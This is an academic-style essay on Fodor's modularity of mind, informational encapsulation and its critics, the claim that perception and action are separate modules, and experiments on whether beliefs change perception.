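# Fodor's modularity of mind and the claim that perception and action are separate modules

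## What did Fodor mean by a module?

Modularity of mind is the idea that the mind consists, at least in part, of separate systems that each do one job with little help from the others. Philosophers and psychologists still argue over the version that the American philosopher Jerry Fodor set out in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He claimed that the systems behind perception and language are modules, but those behind reasoning, belief and planning are not.

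Fodor presented the theory as a revival of faculty psychology, the old view that mental life depends on many different kinds of mechanism. He distinguished two ways of dividing the mind into faculties. The first, which he associated with Plato, divides it by type of operation, so that a single memory and a single power of attention, for example, serve every subject matter. The second, which comes from Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, divides it by subject matter and gives each faculty its own resources. Fodor called Plato's faculties horizontal and Gall's vertical. His modules are vertical faculties, though he did not adopt Gall's claim that the shape of the skull reveals a person's faculties.

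The book also assumes a view of what mental mechanisms do. A mental representation is an inner state that stands for something, such as there being a dog in the road. A mental process is a sequence of transformations of such representations, and it counts as a computation when the transformations respect relations of meaning, such as one claim following from another or supporting it. Someone who hears "7 plus 12" and answers "19" has information about numbers from which the answer follows. Fodor points out that this information does not produce the answer by itself, so there must also be a mechanism that derives the answer from it. He distinguishes the information from the mechanism partly to separate his view from that of the linguist Noam Chomsky, whose "language organ" is, on Fodor's reading, chiefly a body of innate information about possible human languages. A module is a mechanism,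 although it may contain information that it uses.

Fodor places three kinds of mechanism between the senses and belief (*Modularity of Mind*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009, revised 2025). Transducers, such as those in the retina and the cochlea, convert the energy that reaches the body into a signal the mind can compute with, without adding or removing information. Input systems infer from that signal what in the world caused it. Central systems use the results to form beliefs and make plans, which they pass on to the systems that produce behaviour (whether those systems are also modules is a separate question).

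When a driver sees a red traffic light, the retina registers a pattern of light, an input system turns the pattern into a representation of a red lamp some way ahead, and a central system, which has access to the rules of the road, arrives at the belief that the driver must stop. The second step is an inference and can go wrong. A small patch on the retina could come from a pea at arm's length or from a football across a field, and the signal alone does not determine which. Fodor also counts the understanding of speech among the input systems, since it starts from a sensory signal, the sound, and works back to a cause, the sentence that the speaker meant to utter.

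### The nine features

Fodor lists nine features that modules tend to have. In his order, with an example of each:

1. Domain specificity. A module deals with a narrow class of inputs and answers a narrow range of questions. Fodor's candidates include systems for colour, for visual shape, for parsing sentences and for recognising faces, so a module is usually much smaller than a whole sense such as vision.
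2. Mandatory operation. The right stimulus sets the module going, and the person cannot choose otherwise. A native speaker of English cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
3. Limited central accessibility. The person has no conscious access to the steps in between. A listener knows what a sentence meant and has no idea how the sounds became words.
4. Fast processing, which for Fodor means about half a second or less. People who repeat speech aloud as they hear it can lag only about 250 milliseconds behind, roughly one syllable. In a test of matching pictures to descriptions, people were right 70 per cent of the time when each picture appeared for 125 milliseconds, and 96 per cent of the time at 167.
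5. Informational encapsulation. While it processes its input, the module cannot use information held outside its own store. Some visual illusions persist in people who know perfectly well that they are illusions.
6. Shallow outputs. A visual module might deliver the category "dog" or "chair", but it could not deliver "proton", which takes too much theory.
7. Fixed neural architecture. A module runs on its own circuits, as the perception of motion seems to depend on a region of visual cortex known as MT.
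8. Characteristic breakdown patterns. Damage can remove one capacity and spare others. People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise faces, though their thinking may be otherwise normal.
9. Characteristic pace and sequence of development. Children everywhere produce single words at about 12 months, clipped two- or three-word speech at about 18, and complex grammar at about 24.

Several entries are vaguer than they look. Beaulac (2014), in *Back to the Fodor-modules*, asks how broad a "domain" should be, for example whether the detectors for horizontal and vertical lines are two modules or one module for edges. "Shallow" has had at least three readings. The philosopher Peter Carruthers takes it to mean that the output contains no concepts. That fits badly with Fodor's own examples, which include the concept "dog". Beaulac suggests that an output is shallow if no background knowledge has been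 used to reinterpret it, which seems closer to Fodor's text. For example, the driver sees that the lamp is red but has to infer that it means stop.

Fodor says that he is not trying to define his terms and that modularity comes in degrees. When he calls a system modular, he means modular "to some interesting extent". A system can therefore lack one or two of the features on his list and still qualify, so finding a module that is slow or has no fixed place in the brain does little to refute his account. But Fodor calls encapsulation perhaps the most important aspect of modularity, and a system that lacked it altogether would hardly count as modular.

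### What an encapsulated system can use

The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two horizontal lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads, whose fins splay outwards. The line with the splayed fins looks longer, and it still looks longer to someone who has measured both lines and is certain that they are equal.

According to Fodor, this happens because the visual system uses only the signal from the eyes and its proprietary database, which is whatever general assumptions about lines, angles and distances it stores for itself. The result of the measurement is among the person's beliefs, where the visual system cannot access it while it works. So the person's belief contradicts the appearance, which is hard to explain if seeing is just another way of drawing on everything one knows.

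The illusion shows that one belief fails to change one appearance. The general claim that no belief ever changes any appearance needs further evidence. The illusion also does not show that the database is the same in everyone from birth, and Segall, Campbell and Herskovits found in 1966 that adults in some societies are nearly immune to the illusion. This finding is compatible with encapsulation, which concerns the information a system can use at the moment of processing. Years of experience can shape a database that is still closed to what a person learned a minute ago by measuring with a ruler.

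The sentence parser, the system that assigns a grammatical structure to a string of sounds, shows more exactly what information a module can use. In a 1984 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor allowed the parser only two kinds of premise, acoustic information from the transducers and information about the sentence types of the language from its internal grammar. His 1983 book gives the example "they are flying planes", which can mean either that some people are piloting aircraft or that the things in view are aircraft that fly. The parser can derive both structures from its grammar. If the speaker has just pointed at a row of pilots, that fact would help to pick the right structure, but it isn't among the parser's permitted premises. On a strict reading, any use of it must therefore come from outside the parser.

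Information that a system looks up while it works does not count as part of its input. If it did, every system would be encapsulated, because anything it looked up would be input. The contents of the system's database must be fixed in advance for the same reason. When a cough replaces the "s" in "legislatures", listeners report hearing the missing sound, and a defender of encapsulation can reply that the parser's own word list supplied it. But when a gap precedes "eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentions an orange. The word list contains both words, so it can't by itself explain which one they hear. A defender could then add knowledge of axles and oranges to the database, but if such additions are allowed after the fact, the claim that the parser is encapsulated no longer rules anything out.

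### Why encapsulation is supposed to come first

Fodor treats encapsulation as more basic than several of the other features because it seems to explain them. An encapsulated system can draw on only a small store of information, so it has less to search and tends to be fast. Its operation is mandatory because it has no access to a person's wishes and so runs whether or not the person wants it to. This saves more time, since no decision about whether to start is needed. Encapsulation also seems to explain shallow output, because highly specific conclusions take a lot of computation and require background knowledge, which an encapsulated system has little of.

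These are tendencies, not logical consequences. A small database could be badly organised and slow to search, and a system with access to everything might still find what it needs quickly.

Some theorists, such as Brian Scholl and Alan Leslie, fully accept the ordering and hold that encapsulation is the essence of modularity and that the other features follow from it. Max Coltheart holds that the essence is domain specificity. Butterfill (2007), in *What are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?*, takes this disagreement as a sign that such questions can be settled only by stipulation. He asks what the notion of a module is meant to explain, using a case from animal psychology. In 1986 Ken Cheng reported that a disoriented rat finds its location from the geometry of its surroundings alone. It ignores other features of the place even where the geometry leaves two locations possible,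 and even though rats use such features for other purposes. Cheng proposed that the rat has a module for location that works only on geometric information. If "module" simply means "encapsulated process", then Cheng's explanation is that the rat cannot use the other information because it is using a process that cannot use the other information.

Butterfill acknowledges that later researchers have challenged Cheng's findings, but his point does not depend on them. If encapsulation needs explaining, something else has to explain it. Butterfill proposes that the explanation lies in the kind of process involved, since modular cognition is computation in Fodor's strict sense and ordinary thinking is not. Fodor's list can still serve as a description, but the argument suggests that calling a system encapsulated only begins an explanation, which must also say what about the system keeps the information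 out.

### Encapsulation and cognitive penetrability

People easily confuse encapsulation with cognitive penetrability, a term that often appears alongside it. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who introduced the term, called a system cognitively penetrable if the content of a person's beliefs, desires or intentions affects it in a way that makes sense given that content. For example, a man who believes that he is about to lose his job may get a migraine and see flashing lights. His belief has changed his visual experience, but this is not penetration, because the flashes have nothing to do with what he believes. It would be penetration if believing that a banana is yellow made a grey banana look slightly yellow.

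Encapsulation is a stricter condition than impenetrability. An encapsulated system cannot use any information from outside its own store, including information from other perceptual systems, while an impenetrable system only has to be closed to beliefs, desires and the like. On the usual view, every encapsulated system is therefore impenetrable, but an impenetrable system need not be encapsulated. The McGurk effect illustrates the difference. When viewers watch a film of a mouth saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", they hear "da". If the system that processes speech is purely auditory, it has used information from vision and is not encapsulated, but it could still be impenetrable, because the effect need not involve beliefs. Fodor could reply that speech perception is a single module that takes both sound and sight as input, so the effect occurs inside it. Without independent reason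 to think that a single system does this, the reply only redraws the module's boundary to fit the effect.

Philosophers still dispute how modularity relates to impenetrability, and their answers affect what would count as refuting Fodor. Jake Quilty-Dunn holds that perception is modular because its stores of information are impenetrable, and that the effects of attention do not breach them. E. J. Green allows beliefs to influence perception within strict limits and still calls perception modular. Sam Clarke lets mental imagery alter what a module receives, provided that nothing from thought enters the module's database. A single clear case of a belief changing the information that vision uses would be a serious problem for Quilty-Dunn's view. Green and Clarke could accept some such cases and ask how the belief influenced vision.

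One reason for the strict view has been that perception would take impossibly long if it could draw on everything a person knows. But Tyler Brooke-Wilson argues that encapsulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a computation to be feasible. If he is right, the claim that perception is encapsulated needs experimental support.

### Why central systems are not modules

The other half of Fodor's theory is negative, and for it he has an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays it out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

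1. Central systems fix beliefs.
2. Belief fixation is isotropic and Quinean.
3. No encapsulated system can carry out an isotropic and Quinean process.
4. So no encapsulated system can fix beliefs (from 2 and 3).
5. Modules are encapsulated.
6. So belief fixation is not the work of a module (from 4 and 5).
7. So central systems are not modules (from 1 and 6).

"Isotropic" means that anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant to anything else. Fodor took the idea from science, where botany could in principle bear on astronomy if somebody saw the connection. Butterfill gives an everyday example. Sarah's absence from a conference is good evidence that she is ill, until one learns that she went to a cheese factory instead. Nobody listing the facts relevant to Sarah's health in advance would have included the cheese factory.

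"Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, means that the support for a belief depends on the whole system of beliefs it would belong to. For example, scientists prefer hypotheses that are simple and require little change to what they already accept. But they cannot tell how much change a hypothesis requires by examining it alone or with only a few closely related beliefs.

A critic has to deny premise 2, 3 or 5. Premise 3 is the hardest to attack, since a process that may need any belief plainly cannot run in a system without access to most of them. Premise 2 looks easier to attack, because Fodor supports it by analogy with science, and a scientific community has centuries and thousands of members, while a person deciding whether to take an umbrella has a minute. But for the argument to work, everyday belief need not be as wide-ranging as science. It only has to be much more wide-ranging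 than an encapsulated system allows, and the case of Sarah suggests that it is. Critics of premise 2 might do better to focus on particular processes. Even if belief fixation in general is open to everything, some specialised process within central cognition may not be, and Beaulac thinks that many central processes have some modular traits.

Carruthers disputes premise 5 by distinguishing two kinds of encapsulation. A system with narrow-scope encapsulation, which is Fodor's notion, can use no outside information while it works. A system with wide-scope encapsulation can use some outside information but not all of it. If modules need only the wide-scope kind, the argument fails, because a central system might look up particular beliefs as needed without ever having the whole stock available. But this partly changes the subject, because showing that central systems could be modules in Carruthers's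 sense doesn't affect Fodor's conclusion about modules in Fodor's sense.

Fodor found this conclusion depressing. He proposed a "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science", that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. Modules are easier to study than central systems because a scientist can isolate a module and expect it to behave much as it does in place. By 2000 he had gone further, arguing that computations, as he conceived them, are not sensitive to relations that depend on everything else a person believes. Thinking is sensitive to these relations, for example whether Sarah's absence is adequate evidence of illness, so Fodor concluded that not all thinking is computation. Cognitive scientists with a broader notion of computation, including Steven Pinker, reply that this is a problem only for Fodor's notion.

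### Looser modules

Evolutionary psychologists, who explain mental capacities as products of natural selection, proposed that central cognition has modules too. In *Modularity in cognition* (2006), Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban say this proposal, known as massive modularity, includes what Fodor would have called central processes, such as reasoning, judgement and decision making. Fodor called it "modularity thesis gone mad". The anthropologist Dan Sperber quotes the phrase in *In defense of massive modularity* (2001) but disagrees. He thinks Fodor's later arguments on the whole favour massive modularity, though he grants that the best anyone can do at present is speculate intelligently.

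Massive modularity relies on a weaker notion of a module than Fodor's. Carruthers says the thesis is remotely plausible only if we drop shallow outputs, speed, much of the innateness, and encapsulation in Fodor's sense. This leaves little more than two requirements, that damage can affect the system separately and that the rest of the mind has no access to its inner workings. Barrett and Kurzban require even less. They define a module as a functionally specialised mechanism, meaning one with a particular job, and leave open how it does that job.

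Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue from evolution that the whole mind is made of such modules. Human ancestors repeatedly faced the same problems, such as finding food, shelter and mates. Specialised systems solve recurrent problems faster and more reliably than general ones, so natural selection would have favoured a mind full of them. Richard Samuels doubts that specialised systems would have had this advantage, since a few general-purpose devices with a library of specialised programs might have done as well. Carruthers argues instead that a mental computation has to finish in reasonable time, so each system must be cut off from at least some of the information in the mind. Samuels has a good reply to this too, which is that a system can have access to all of that information without having to search through all of it.

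Fodor's main objection to massive modularity in 2000 was that something has to send each perceptual output to the right specialist module, and that whatever does this must handle all subjects, so it cannot itself be a specialist. Barrett replies that central modules could work like enzymes, which float among many molecules and bind only to those that fit, without anything directing them. Each module could likewise respond only to the outputs that fit it from a common pool. This seems enough to show that massive modularity is possible. The evidence that it is true is weaker. A favourite example is a supposed module for reasoning about social exchange, but people who lose that ability also have other social impairments.

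Beaulac has a different objection to the looser notions, which is that they are uninformative. A chemist learns much less from being told that a substance is a non-metal than from being told that it is oxygen. Similarly, to call a process a module in Barrett's sense is to say that it has a function, which few psychologists would have denied of any process. In practice, the looser notions also risk equivocation. Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Selected Modules*, accuse evolutionary psychologists of moving between several criteria and taking evidence for modularity in one sense as evidence for it in another. For example, a system for recognising faces could be highly specialised and still use beliefs about who is likely to be in the room. It would be a module for Barrett and Kurzban but would fail Fodor's central test.

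In *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) argue that this ambiguity is the source of the whole debate over massive modularity, which has gone on for some 40 years. They call the debate ill-posed and confused because its two sides describe the mind at different levels. Evolutionary psychologists work at a functional level, where they ask what each mechanism does and call anything specialised a module. Their critics work at an intentional level, where they describe an agent who believes and wants things. At that level, a module is a part of the mind that the agent can't influence because it is encapsulated. If they are right, "the mind is entirely modular" and "central cognition is not modular" could both be true.

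Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, replies that this misdescribes both camps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his argument, most defenders of massive modularity require modules to be domain-specific, not just to have a function, and some opponents also use domain specificity rather than encapsulation as the test. These people mean the same thing by "module" and disagree about how much of the mind consists of mechanisms with a restricted subject matter. Egeland seems right that a real question remains, but Fodor's argument about central systems addresses a different one. His argument depends on encapsulation, and a mechanism can have a restricted subject matter without being restricted in the information it can use.

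## Did Fodor say that perception and action are separate modules?

Fodor did not say that perception and action are separate modules. He argued that input systems are modules and said almost nothing about the systems that control movement. On page 42 of his book, he names these systems as candidates for modularity and says he would be pleased if his arguments turned out to apply to them too, but adds, "I don't propose to investigate that possibility here." The philosopher Myrto Mylopoulos quotes the passage in *Modularity of the motor system*, a post on the iCog blog, and notes that researchers have paid the motor system far less attention than the senses.

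Fodor's arguments about perception would not automatically apply to action. Part of his evidence that perception is encapsulated is that some illusions persist in people who know they are illusions. The matching evidence for movement, which Fodor did not look for, would be an action that keeps going wrong in a person who knows how to correct it.

Ignatius Mattingly and Alvin Liberman, who studied speech, pointed out in a 1985 commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that Fodor makes "only passing mention" of output systems such as those for walking and hand gestures.

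### How the claim became attached to his name

Later writers have nonetheless credited Fodor with the view that motor systems are modular. Colombo (2013), in *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate*, writes that for Fodor only language and "peripheral (i.e. perceptual and motor)" systems are modular, citing Fodor's books of 1983 and 2000. The 2000 book is no better a source for motor modules than the 1983 one, since, according to the philosopher Robert Wilson, it repeats the earlier case against extending modularity beyond input systems.

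Baltieri and Buckley (2018) go further in *The modularity of action and perception revisited*, tracing to Fodor the idea that the perceptual and motor systems are separate, encapsulated components at the edges of the organism, with thought in the middle. They add that the exact meaning of Fodor's idea is still in dispute, but the works they cite for this disagree about what makes something a module. That dispute gives no reason to add motor systems to Fodor's list. Their *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) again cites him for the view that perceptual and motor processes are "fundamentally modular".

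The AI researcher Joanna Bryson has given both readings. In *Modular representations of cognitive phenomena in AI psychology and neuroscience*, she accurately reports page 42, where Fodor pleads ignorance of motor systems and concentrates on perception. But in *Modularity and specialized learning*, she writes that the parts of intelligence he divides into modules are perception "and (separately) action". Reference works tend to be more careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits Fodor's modules to the systems behind perception and language, and the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* says that his modules are more or less the same as his input systems.

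Fodor argued that the input systems, which lie between the senses and thought, are modules. He only hoped that the same was true of the systems that receive plans from thought and produce behaviour. Saying that he held perception and action to be separate modules presents this hope as a thesis. It also tends to merge his many small modules into two large ones, perception and action. The mistake is easy to make because symmetry suggests that if the input systems are modules, the output systems are too.

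An experiment showing that perceiving and moving are closely intertwined would count against the view that Baltieri and Buckley describe. It would count against Fodor's own view only if it also showed that an input system uses information from outside its own store.

### The classical sandwich

In her book *Consciousness in Action* (1998), the philosopher Susan Hurley criticised the picture of thought as lying between perception and action, which she called the input-output picture of the mind, or the classical sandwich. Her paper *The shared circuits model (SCM)* (2008) describes it as the view that perception is input from world to mind, action is output from mind to world, and cognition is the filling.

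*Self emerges from the myths* (1999), a review of her book in *Times Higher Education*, gives an example. A man sees a cricket ball coming at him and ducks. He hears a window break behind him, sees a boy holding a bat, and boxes the boy's ears. It is natural to divide this into inputs (the sight of the ball and the boy, the sound of the glass) and outputs (the ducking and the blow), with the man's mind turning one into the other.

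Hurley was describing an assumption she found across philosophy and the sciences of the mind and thought was wrong. She was not setting out Fodor's theory. The sandwich gives an order of events, whereas encapsulation limits the information a system can use. A theorist can accept the order without the limit, for instance by holding that a person's beliefs affect everything she sees, but that she still first sees, then decides, then moves.

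Hurley (2001) separated two assumptions within the traditional picture. One is that causal influence runs mainly from perception to action. The other is that perception and action are related only as means to each other, in that we look in order to act well and move in order to see better. Noë (2006), who rejects the second assumption, illustrates it in *Precis of Action in perception* with a photographer who may have to carry a camera up a hill to get a picture. Carrying the camera makes the picture possible but isn't part of it, and the picture would have the same qualities however the camera got there. On the traditional view, moving one's body is related to seeing in the same way.

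Hurley argued that the picture conflates two levels of description. In a 2002 review of *Consciousness in Action*, Fernández explains that the distinction between perception and action applies to persons, who see buses and decide to catch them, while the distinction between input and output applies to the mechanisms inside a person, which receive and send signals. The two distinctions need not match.

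### Five claims in one picture

Once writers combine the sandwich with Fodor's modules, the result contains at least five claims:

1. Perception is encapsulated from belief.
2. The motor system is encapsulated from belief. This cannot mean that no thought ever reaches it, because, as Mylopoulos points out, every intentional action is evidence that intentions do. The claim has to be that an intention, say to pick up a cup, sets the system going, and that the system then works out the muscle commands without consulting anything else the person believes.
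3. Perception and the motor system are encapsulated from each other. Each may receive the other's finished results, but neither can use the other's stored information or its intermediate steps.
4. Influence runs one way, from perception to action, usually by way of thought.
5. Perceiving and acting are only means to each other. Neither is part of what the other is.

The claims about encapsulation together make up the separate-modules claim that later writers credit to Fodor. One-way influence and the means-only relation come from Hurley's account of the traditional picture. Of these five claims, Fodor argued for the encapsulation of perception from belief, and he hoped that something similar would hold for the motor system. He is also half committed to the mutual encapsulation of perception and movement, because strict encapsulation keeps the motor system's information out of vision along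 with the person's beliefs, unless a motor signal counts as one of vision's regular inputs.

These claims do not stand or fall together, and several real positions accept some of them and reject others.

Mattingly and Liberman accepted encapsulated modules but denied that the perception and production of speech are separate. They allowed that many systems linking sensing to movement have distinct parts. A gannet diving for fish, for example, adjusts its posture as it sees the water getting closer, so it must have one component that detects the distance and another that starts the response. Whether we call this one system or two connected systems makes little difference. But they argued that understanding a sentence and planning one rely on the same grammar, so they proposed a single language module whose components do both jobs. They compared it to an electrical circuit, where the same equation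 holds wherever one decides to measure the input and output. The argument assumes that nature, like a good engineer, would not build the same thing twice, which is plausible but isn't evidence. The position is still coherent, because such a module could be closed to everything else the person knows without having an internal division between perception and action.

The efference copy gives the opposite combination. When a person's eyes move, the image sweeps across the retina, yet the room does not seem to move. On the standard explanation, the motor system sends a copy of its command to the visual system, which then compensates for the movement. If so, influence also runs from action back to perception, and the one-way claim is false. But the two systems may still be encapsulated from each other, because what passes between them is a finished command. Baltieri and Buckley make the related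 point that constant feedback from the environment is not enough to rule out the sandwich. Control engineers, for example, routinely build machines that run in a loop but have separate parts for estimating and for acting.

One can also deny that perception is encapsulated from belief and still hold that perception and action are separate. Suppose that expecting a snake makes a coiled rope look like a snake. The person's belief has then changed what she sees, but her motor system may still receive information about the rope only from the end result of perception.

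The two assumptions that Hurley distinguished are also independent of each other. She rejected both, but on her reading behaviourism rejected only one. It kept the one-way flow from stimulus to response but gave up the idea that perception and action are merely means to each other. A behaviourist might say that perceiving red consists partly in being disposed to respond to red things, which makes behaviour part of what perception is. Ecological theories, which treat perception as something an animal does while exploring its surroundings, rejected only the other assumption. They replaced the one-way flow with a circle, in which moving changes what the animal sees and seeing guides how it moves, but they still treated perception and action as means to each other.

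The circle alone does not seem enough to refute the means-only claim, though much writing on the subject moves quickly from one to the other. Ward warns against this in *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism*. He distinguishes the causal interdependence of sensory input and motor output from the constitutive interdependence of perception and agency, where neither could exist without the other because of what each is. On his reading, Hurley did not think that one could simply infer the second from the first, and she gave separate arguments for it. A driver's steering changes her view of the road and her view changes her steering, many times a minute, but it doesn't follow that steering is part of what seeing is. Experiments that reveal loops between sensing and moving are therefore direct evidence against one-way influence, but they count against the means-only claim only with a further argument.

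### Two opposite uses of "vertical"

The words "vertical" and "horizontal" can confuse anyone who reads Fodor alongside Hurley. Fodor's vertical faculties each have their own subject matter, while his horizontal faculties serve all subject matters. His list of traditional horizontal faculties includes attention, imagination and perception. So dividing the mind into general powers of perceiving, thinking and acting is, in his terms, a horizontal division.

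Hurley calls the same division vertical. So does the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose robots have no central planner. According to LibreTexts' *Horizontal Layers of Control*, Brooks treats the sandwich as a set of vertical layers that keep perception and action apart, and proposes horizontal layers that connect them directly. On a diagram with the senses at the left edge and the muscles at the right, perceiving, thinking and acting are columns side by side. A unit that handles one activity from start to finish, such as avoiding obstacles, is a row running from one edge to the other. Fodor's diagram has different columns, one for each subject matter, and a horizontal faculty cuts across all of them.

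| What the unit is | Fodor's word | Hurley's and Brooks's word |
|---|---|---|
| A general stage, such as all of perceiving | horizontal | vertical |
| A unit for one activity, from sensing to moving | vertical | horizontal |
| A Fodor module, such as one for recognising faces | vertical | vertical |

The last row is the easiest to misread, because Hurley and Fodor both call his modules vertical, but for different reasons. *Two views of emotional perception* (2008), a chapter on whether emotions are a kind of perception, notes that Hurley contrasts Fodor's vertical modules with horizontal ones. She calls them vertical because they belong to the perceiving stage and stop before action, while Fodor calls them vertical because each has its own subject matter. In *Representing cognitive phenomena in biological systems*, Bryson matches Fodor's vertical capacities to the "behaviors" of Brooks's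 robots. She adds that a behavior requires a longer stream of processing than a Fodor module, since it has to run all the way from perception to action.

Mattingly and Liberman end their commentary by suggesting that the mind is "more vertical than even Fodor thinks", meaning that a single faculty may both perceive and act. In Hurley's vocabulary that would make the mind more horizontal, so a reader using her terms could take their conclusion to mean the opposite.

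A theory can divide the mind by stage, into perceiving, thinking and acting, or by task, into units that each run from sensing to acting for one kind of activity. Fodor uses stage to locate modules, which he places in perception and language, and subject matter to tell them apart. He does not divide the mind by task, since his modules pass their results to thought and have no part in what the person then does.

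## Does what we believe or intend change what we perceive?

Psychologists have been trying since the 1940s to show that what people want or believe changes what they see. In 1947 Jerome Bruner and C. C. Goodman asked children to adjust a patch of light until it matched the size of a coin in their hand. The children made the patch too large, and poor children overshot by more than rich ones. The finding started the New Look, a movement that treated perception as something people construct partly from their needs and expectations. Later researchers disagreed about whether the finding held up. Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, cite a follow-up that found the effect only when people judged the coins from memory. Stokes and Bergeron (2015), in *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*, list several studies that broadly replicated the original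 finding.

Interest in this question has revived since the 1990s. Firestone and Scholl count more than 175 papers since 1995 that report effects of beliefs, desires, emotions or actions on vision, and argue that none gives compelling evidence of such effects.

Compelling evidence that beliefs change perception would have to show that the object looks different, not only that people describe it differently, and that the belief affects how the visual system processes its input. Someone who closes her eyes because she wants darkness changes what she sees, but only by changing the input. Many nerve fibres run from "higher" brain areas back to visual ones, but both pairs of authors agree that this is not enough to show that beliefs affect vision, since there is no accepted map of where beliefs are in the brain.

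### Desire, effort and distance

Balcetis and Dunning (2010), in *Wishful Seeing*, reported five experiments in which people judged desirable things to be closer than less desirable ones. Thirsty people, for example, gave shorter estimates of the distance to a bottle of water. In another experiment, people threw a beanbag at a gift card on the floor, and whoever threw closest won the card. According to Scientific American, throws at a $25 card landed nine inches short on average, while throws at a worthless card went an inch too far. People can easily adjust a verbal estimate to please the experimenter, but a throw seems to reveal where they see the target.

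But people who want to win money also have a reason to throw differently. They might aim short because they expect the bag to bounce, or because they suspect that overshooting will disqualify them, whereas people throwing at a worthless card don't need such tactics. Firestone and Scholl report that people threw farther when Frank Durgin and colleagues changed the task to hitting the card. They also point out that the value of a place affects how far away people think it is even when they can't see it, as with Coney Island. That effect can't be visual, so desire can change estimates of distance without changing perception.

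Other experiments concern intention. Witt, Proffitt and Epstein (2004), in *Perceiving distance*, found that people who threw a heavy ball at a target judged it to be farther away than people who threw a light one, but only if they intended to throw again rather than walk to the target. The effort of walking affected estimates only when people intended to walk. Witt, Proffitt and Epstein (2010), in *When and how are spatial perceptions scaled?*, describe a mechanism that would explain this, in which the visual system converts visual angles and signals about the eyes' adjustment into units suited to the intended action. If so, an intention would help to determine how far away things look.

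A simpler explanation is that people who struggle to reach a target conclude that it must be farther away than it looks. In 2009 Woods, Philbeck and Danoff tested this by asking one group how far away the target "visually appears" and another how far away it felt, "taking all nonvisual factors into account". They told the second group to go by the feeling if it differed from how far away the target looked. If a heavy ball makes the target look farther away, both groups should have shown the effect. Only the second group did, as expected if the ball changes only what people conclude.

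The follow-up shows that judgement can produce the whole effect by itself. Judgement also seems able to explain why intention matters, since people who are about to throw have more reason to think about how hard the last throw was. The follow-up doesn't prove that the people in the 2004 study answered in the second way, because their instructions didn't specify which kind of estimate to give. A small change in appearance could also have gone undetected in the first group.

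Some participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to find. A well-known study reported that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. Durgin and colleagues gave participants a cover story, that the backpack held monitoring equipment, and the effect disappeared. When they questioned participants afterwards, they found that only those who had guessed the hypothesis had shown the effect. *Task Construal Influences Estimations of the Environment* (2021) also used cover stories. Participants put objects of different weights on shelves, hopped to a target on one leg, or carried a light or heavy backpack. The first three of its four experiments found no effect of effort on estimates of height or distance.

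Firestone and Scholl have a more ingenious test, which they name after the painter El Greco. People once attributed his elongated figures to an eye defect that stretched everything he saw, but he would have seen his canvas as stretched too, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. The same reasoning applies to a report that gaps look narrower to people holding a wide rod, supposedly because the rod makes the gaps harder to walk through. In the original study, participants matched the width of the gap with a measuring tape. Firestone and Scholl had them match it with a second gap, which should have looked narrower as well, making the effect vanish. The effect remained, so the rod can't have changed how wide the gaps looked.

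### Attention and memory

In 2008 Witt and other colleagues reported that success at golf makes the hole look larger. This may be a real change in appearance, since things tend to look larger when people attend to them. In follow-up experiments, the effect disappeared when something, such as the moving blades of a toy windmill, drew attention away from the hole at the moment of the stroke. So success may change how large the hole looks only by changing where the golfer looks or what she concentrates on.

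Firestone and Scholl deny that cognition penetrates perception when people change what they see by shifting their attention. Switching off the light has the same effect on vision whatever the reason for doing it, and they think the same is true of attending to something. For example, people can deliberately switch between two ways of seeing a Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube in which either of two faces can appear to be in front. Paul Churchland took this to show that people's assumptions control what they see. Later studies found that the switch depends on which corner people attend to. Quilty-Dunn's version of modularity relies on the same point about attention.

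The comparison with a light switch works best when attention only selects a place or an object. It works less well if a belief that something is red makes the visual system give more weight to evidence of redness. The person's perception would then depend on the content of the belief, which is what penetration means. Firestone and Scholl accept that attention sometimes does more than select an input, and admit they have less experimental support for the attention explanation than for their others.

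Effects on memory can also look like effects on perception. In one experiment, words appeared for 40 to 60 milliseconds, and people identified moral words such as "illegal" more accurately than other words. The researchers concluded that moral words are easier to see. But the moral words were related to one another, and reading "illegal" makes "justice" easier to retrieve from memory. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with clothing words, such as "robe" and "slippers", and found the same advantage.

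### The grey banana

Remembered colours are a harder case for defenders of encapsulation. Hansen, Olkkonen and colleagues (2006), in *Memory modulates color appearance*, showed people photographs of fruit on a grey background and asked them to adjust the colour until the fruit looked grey. People overshot, making a banana slightly blue, for example, as if a truly grey banana still looked yellow to them and they had to cancel the yellow. They set plain discs accurately to grey.

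According to Stokes and Bergeron, the researchers found that people overshot grey by an average of 8.23 per cent of the distance from grey to the fruit's usual colour. If a banana's usual yellow were 100 steps from grey, people would stop about 8 steps into blue. This overshoot is roughly three to five times the smallest difference that people can detect.

A later study by Witzel and colleagues used manufactured objects and cartoon characters, such as a Smurf, the Pink Panther and a Coca-Cola logo. The effect averaged 3.31 per cent across 14 such items and was largest, at 10.3 per cent, for a blue Nivea tin. Objects with no usual colour, such as socks, and objects that are normally colourless, such as golf balls, showed no such effect. Because the effect occurs with manufactured objects, it is unlikely to arise simply because evolution made human vision sensitive to the colours of ripe fruit.

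Stokes and Bergeron argue that the best explanation is that beliefs or concepts change how the objects look. They say memory of a past appearance can't explain the effect, because the picture stays in view while people adjust it. Judgement is also an unlikely explanation, since people would have to see a bluish banana, intend to report what they see, and still call it grey. The El Greco argument doesn't help the sceptic either, because people adjust the banana itself rather than match it to a second one.

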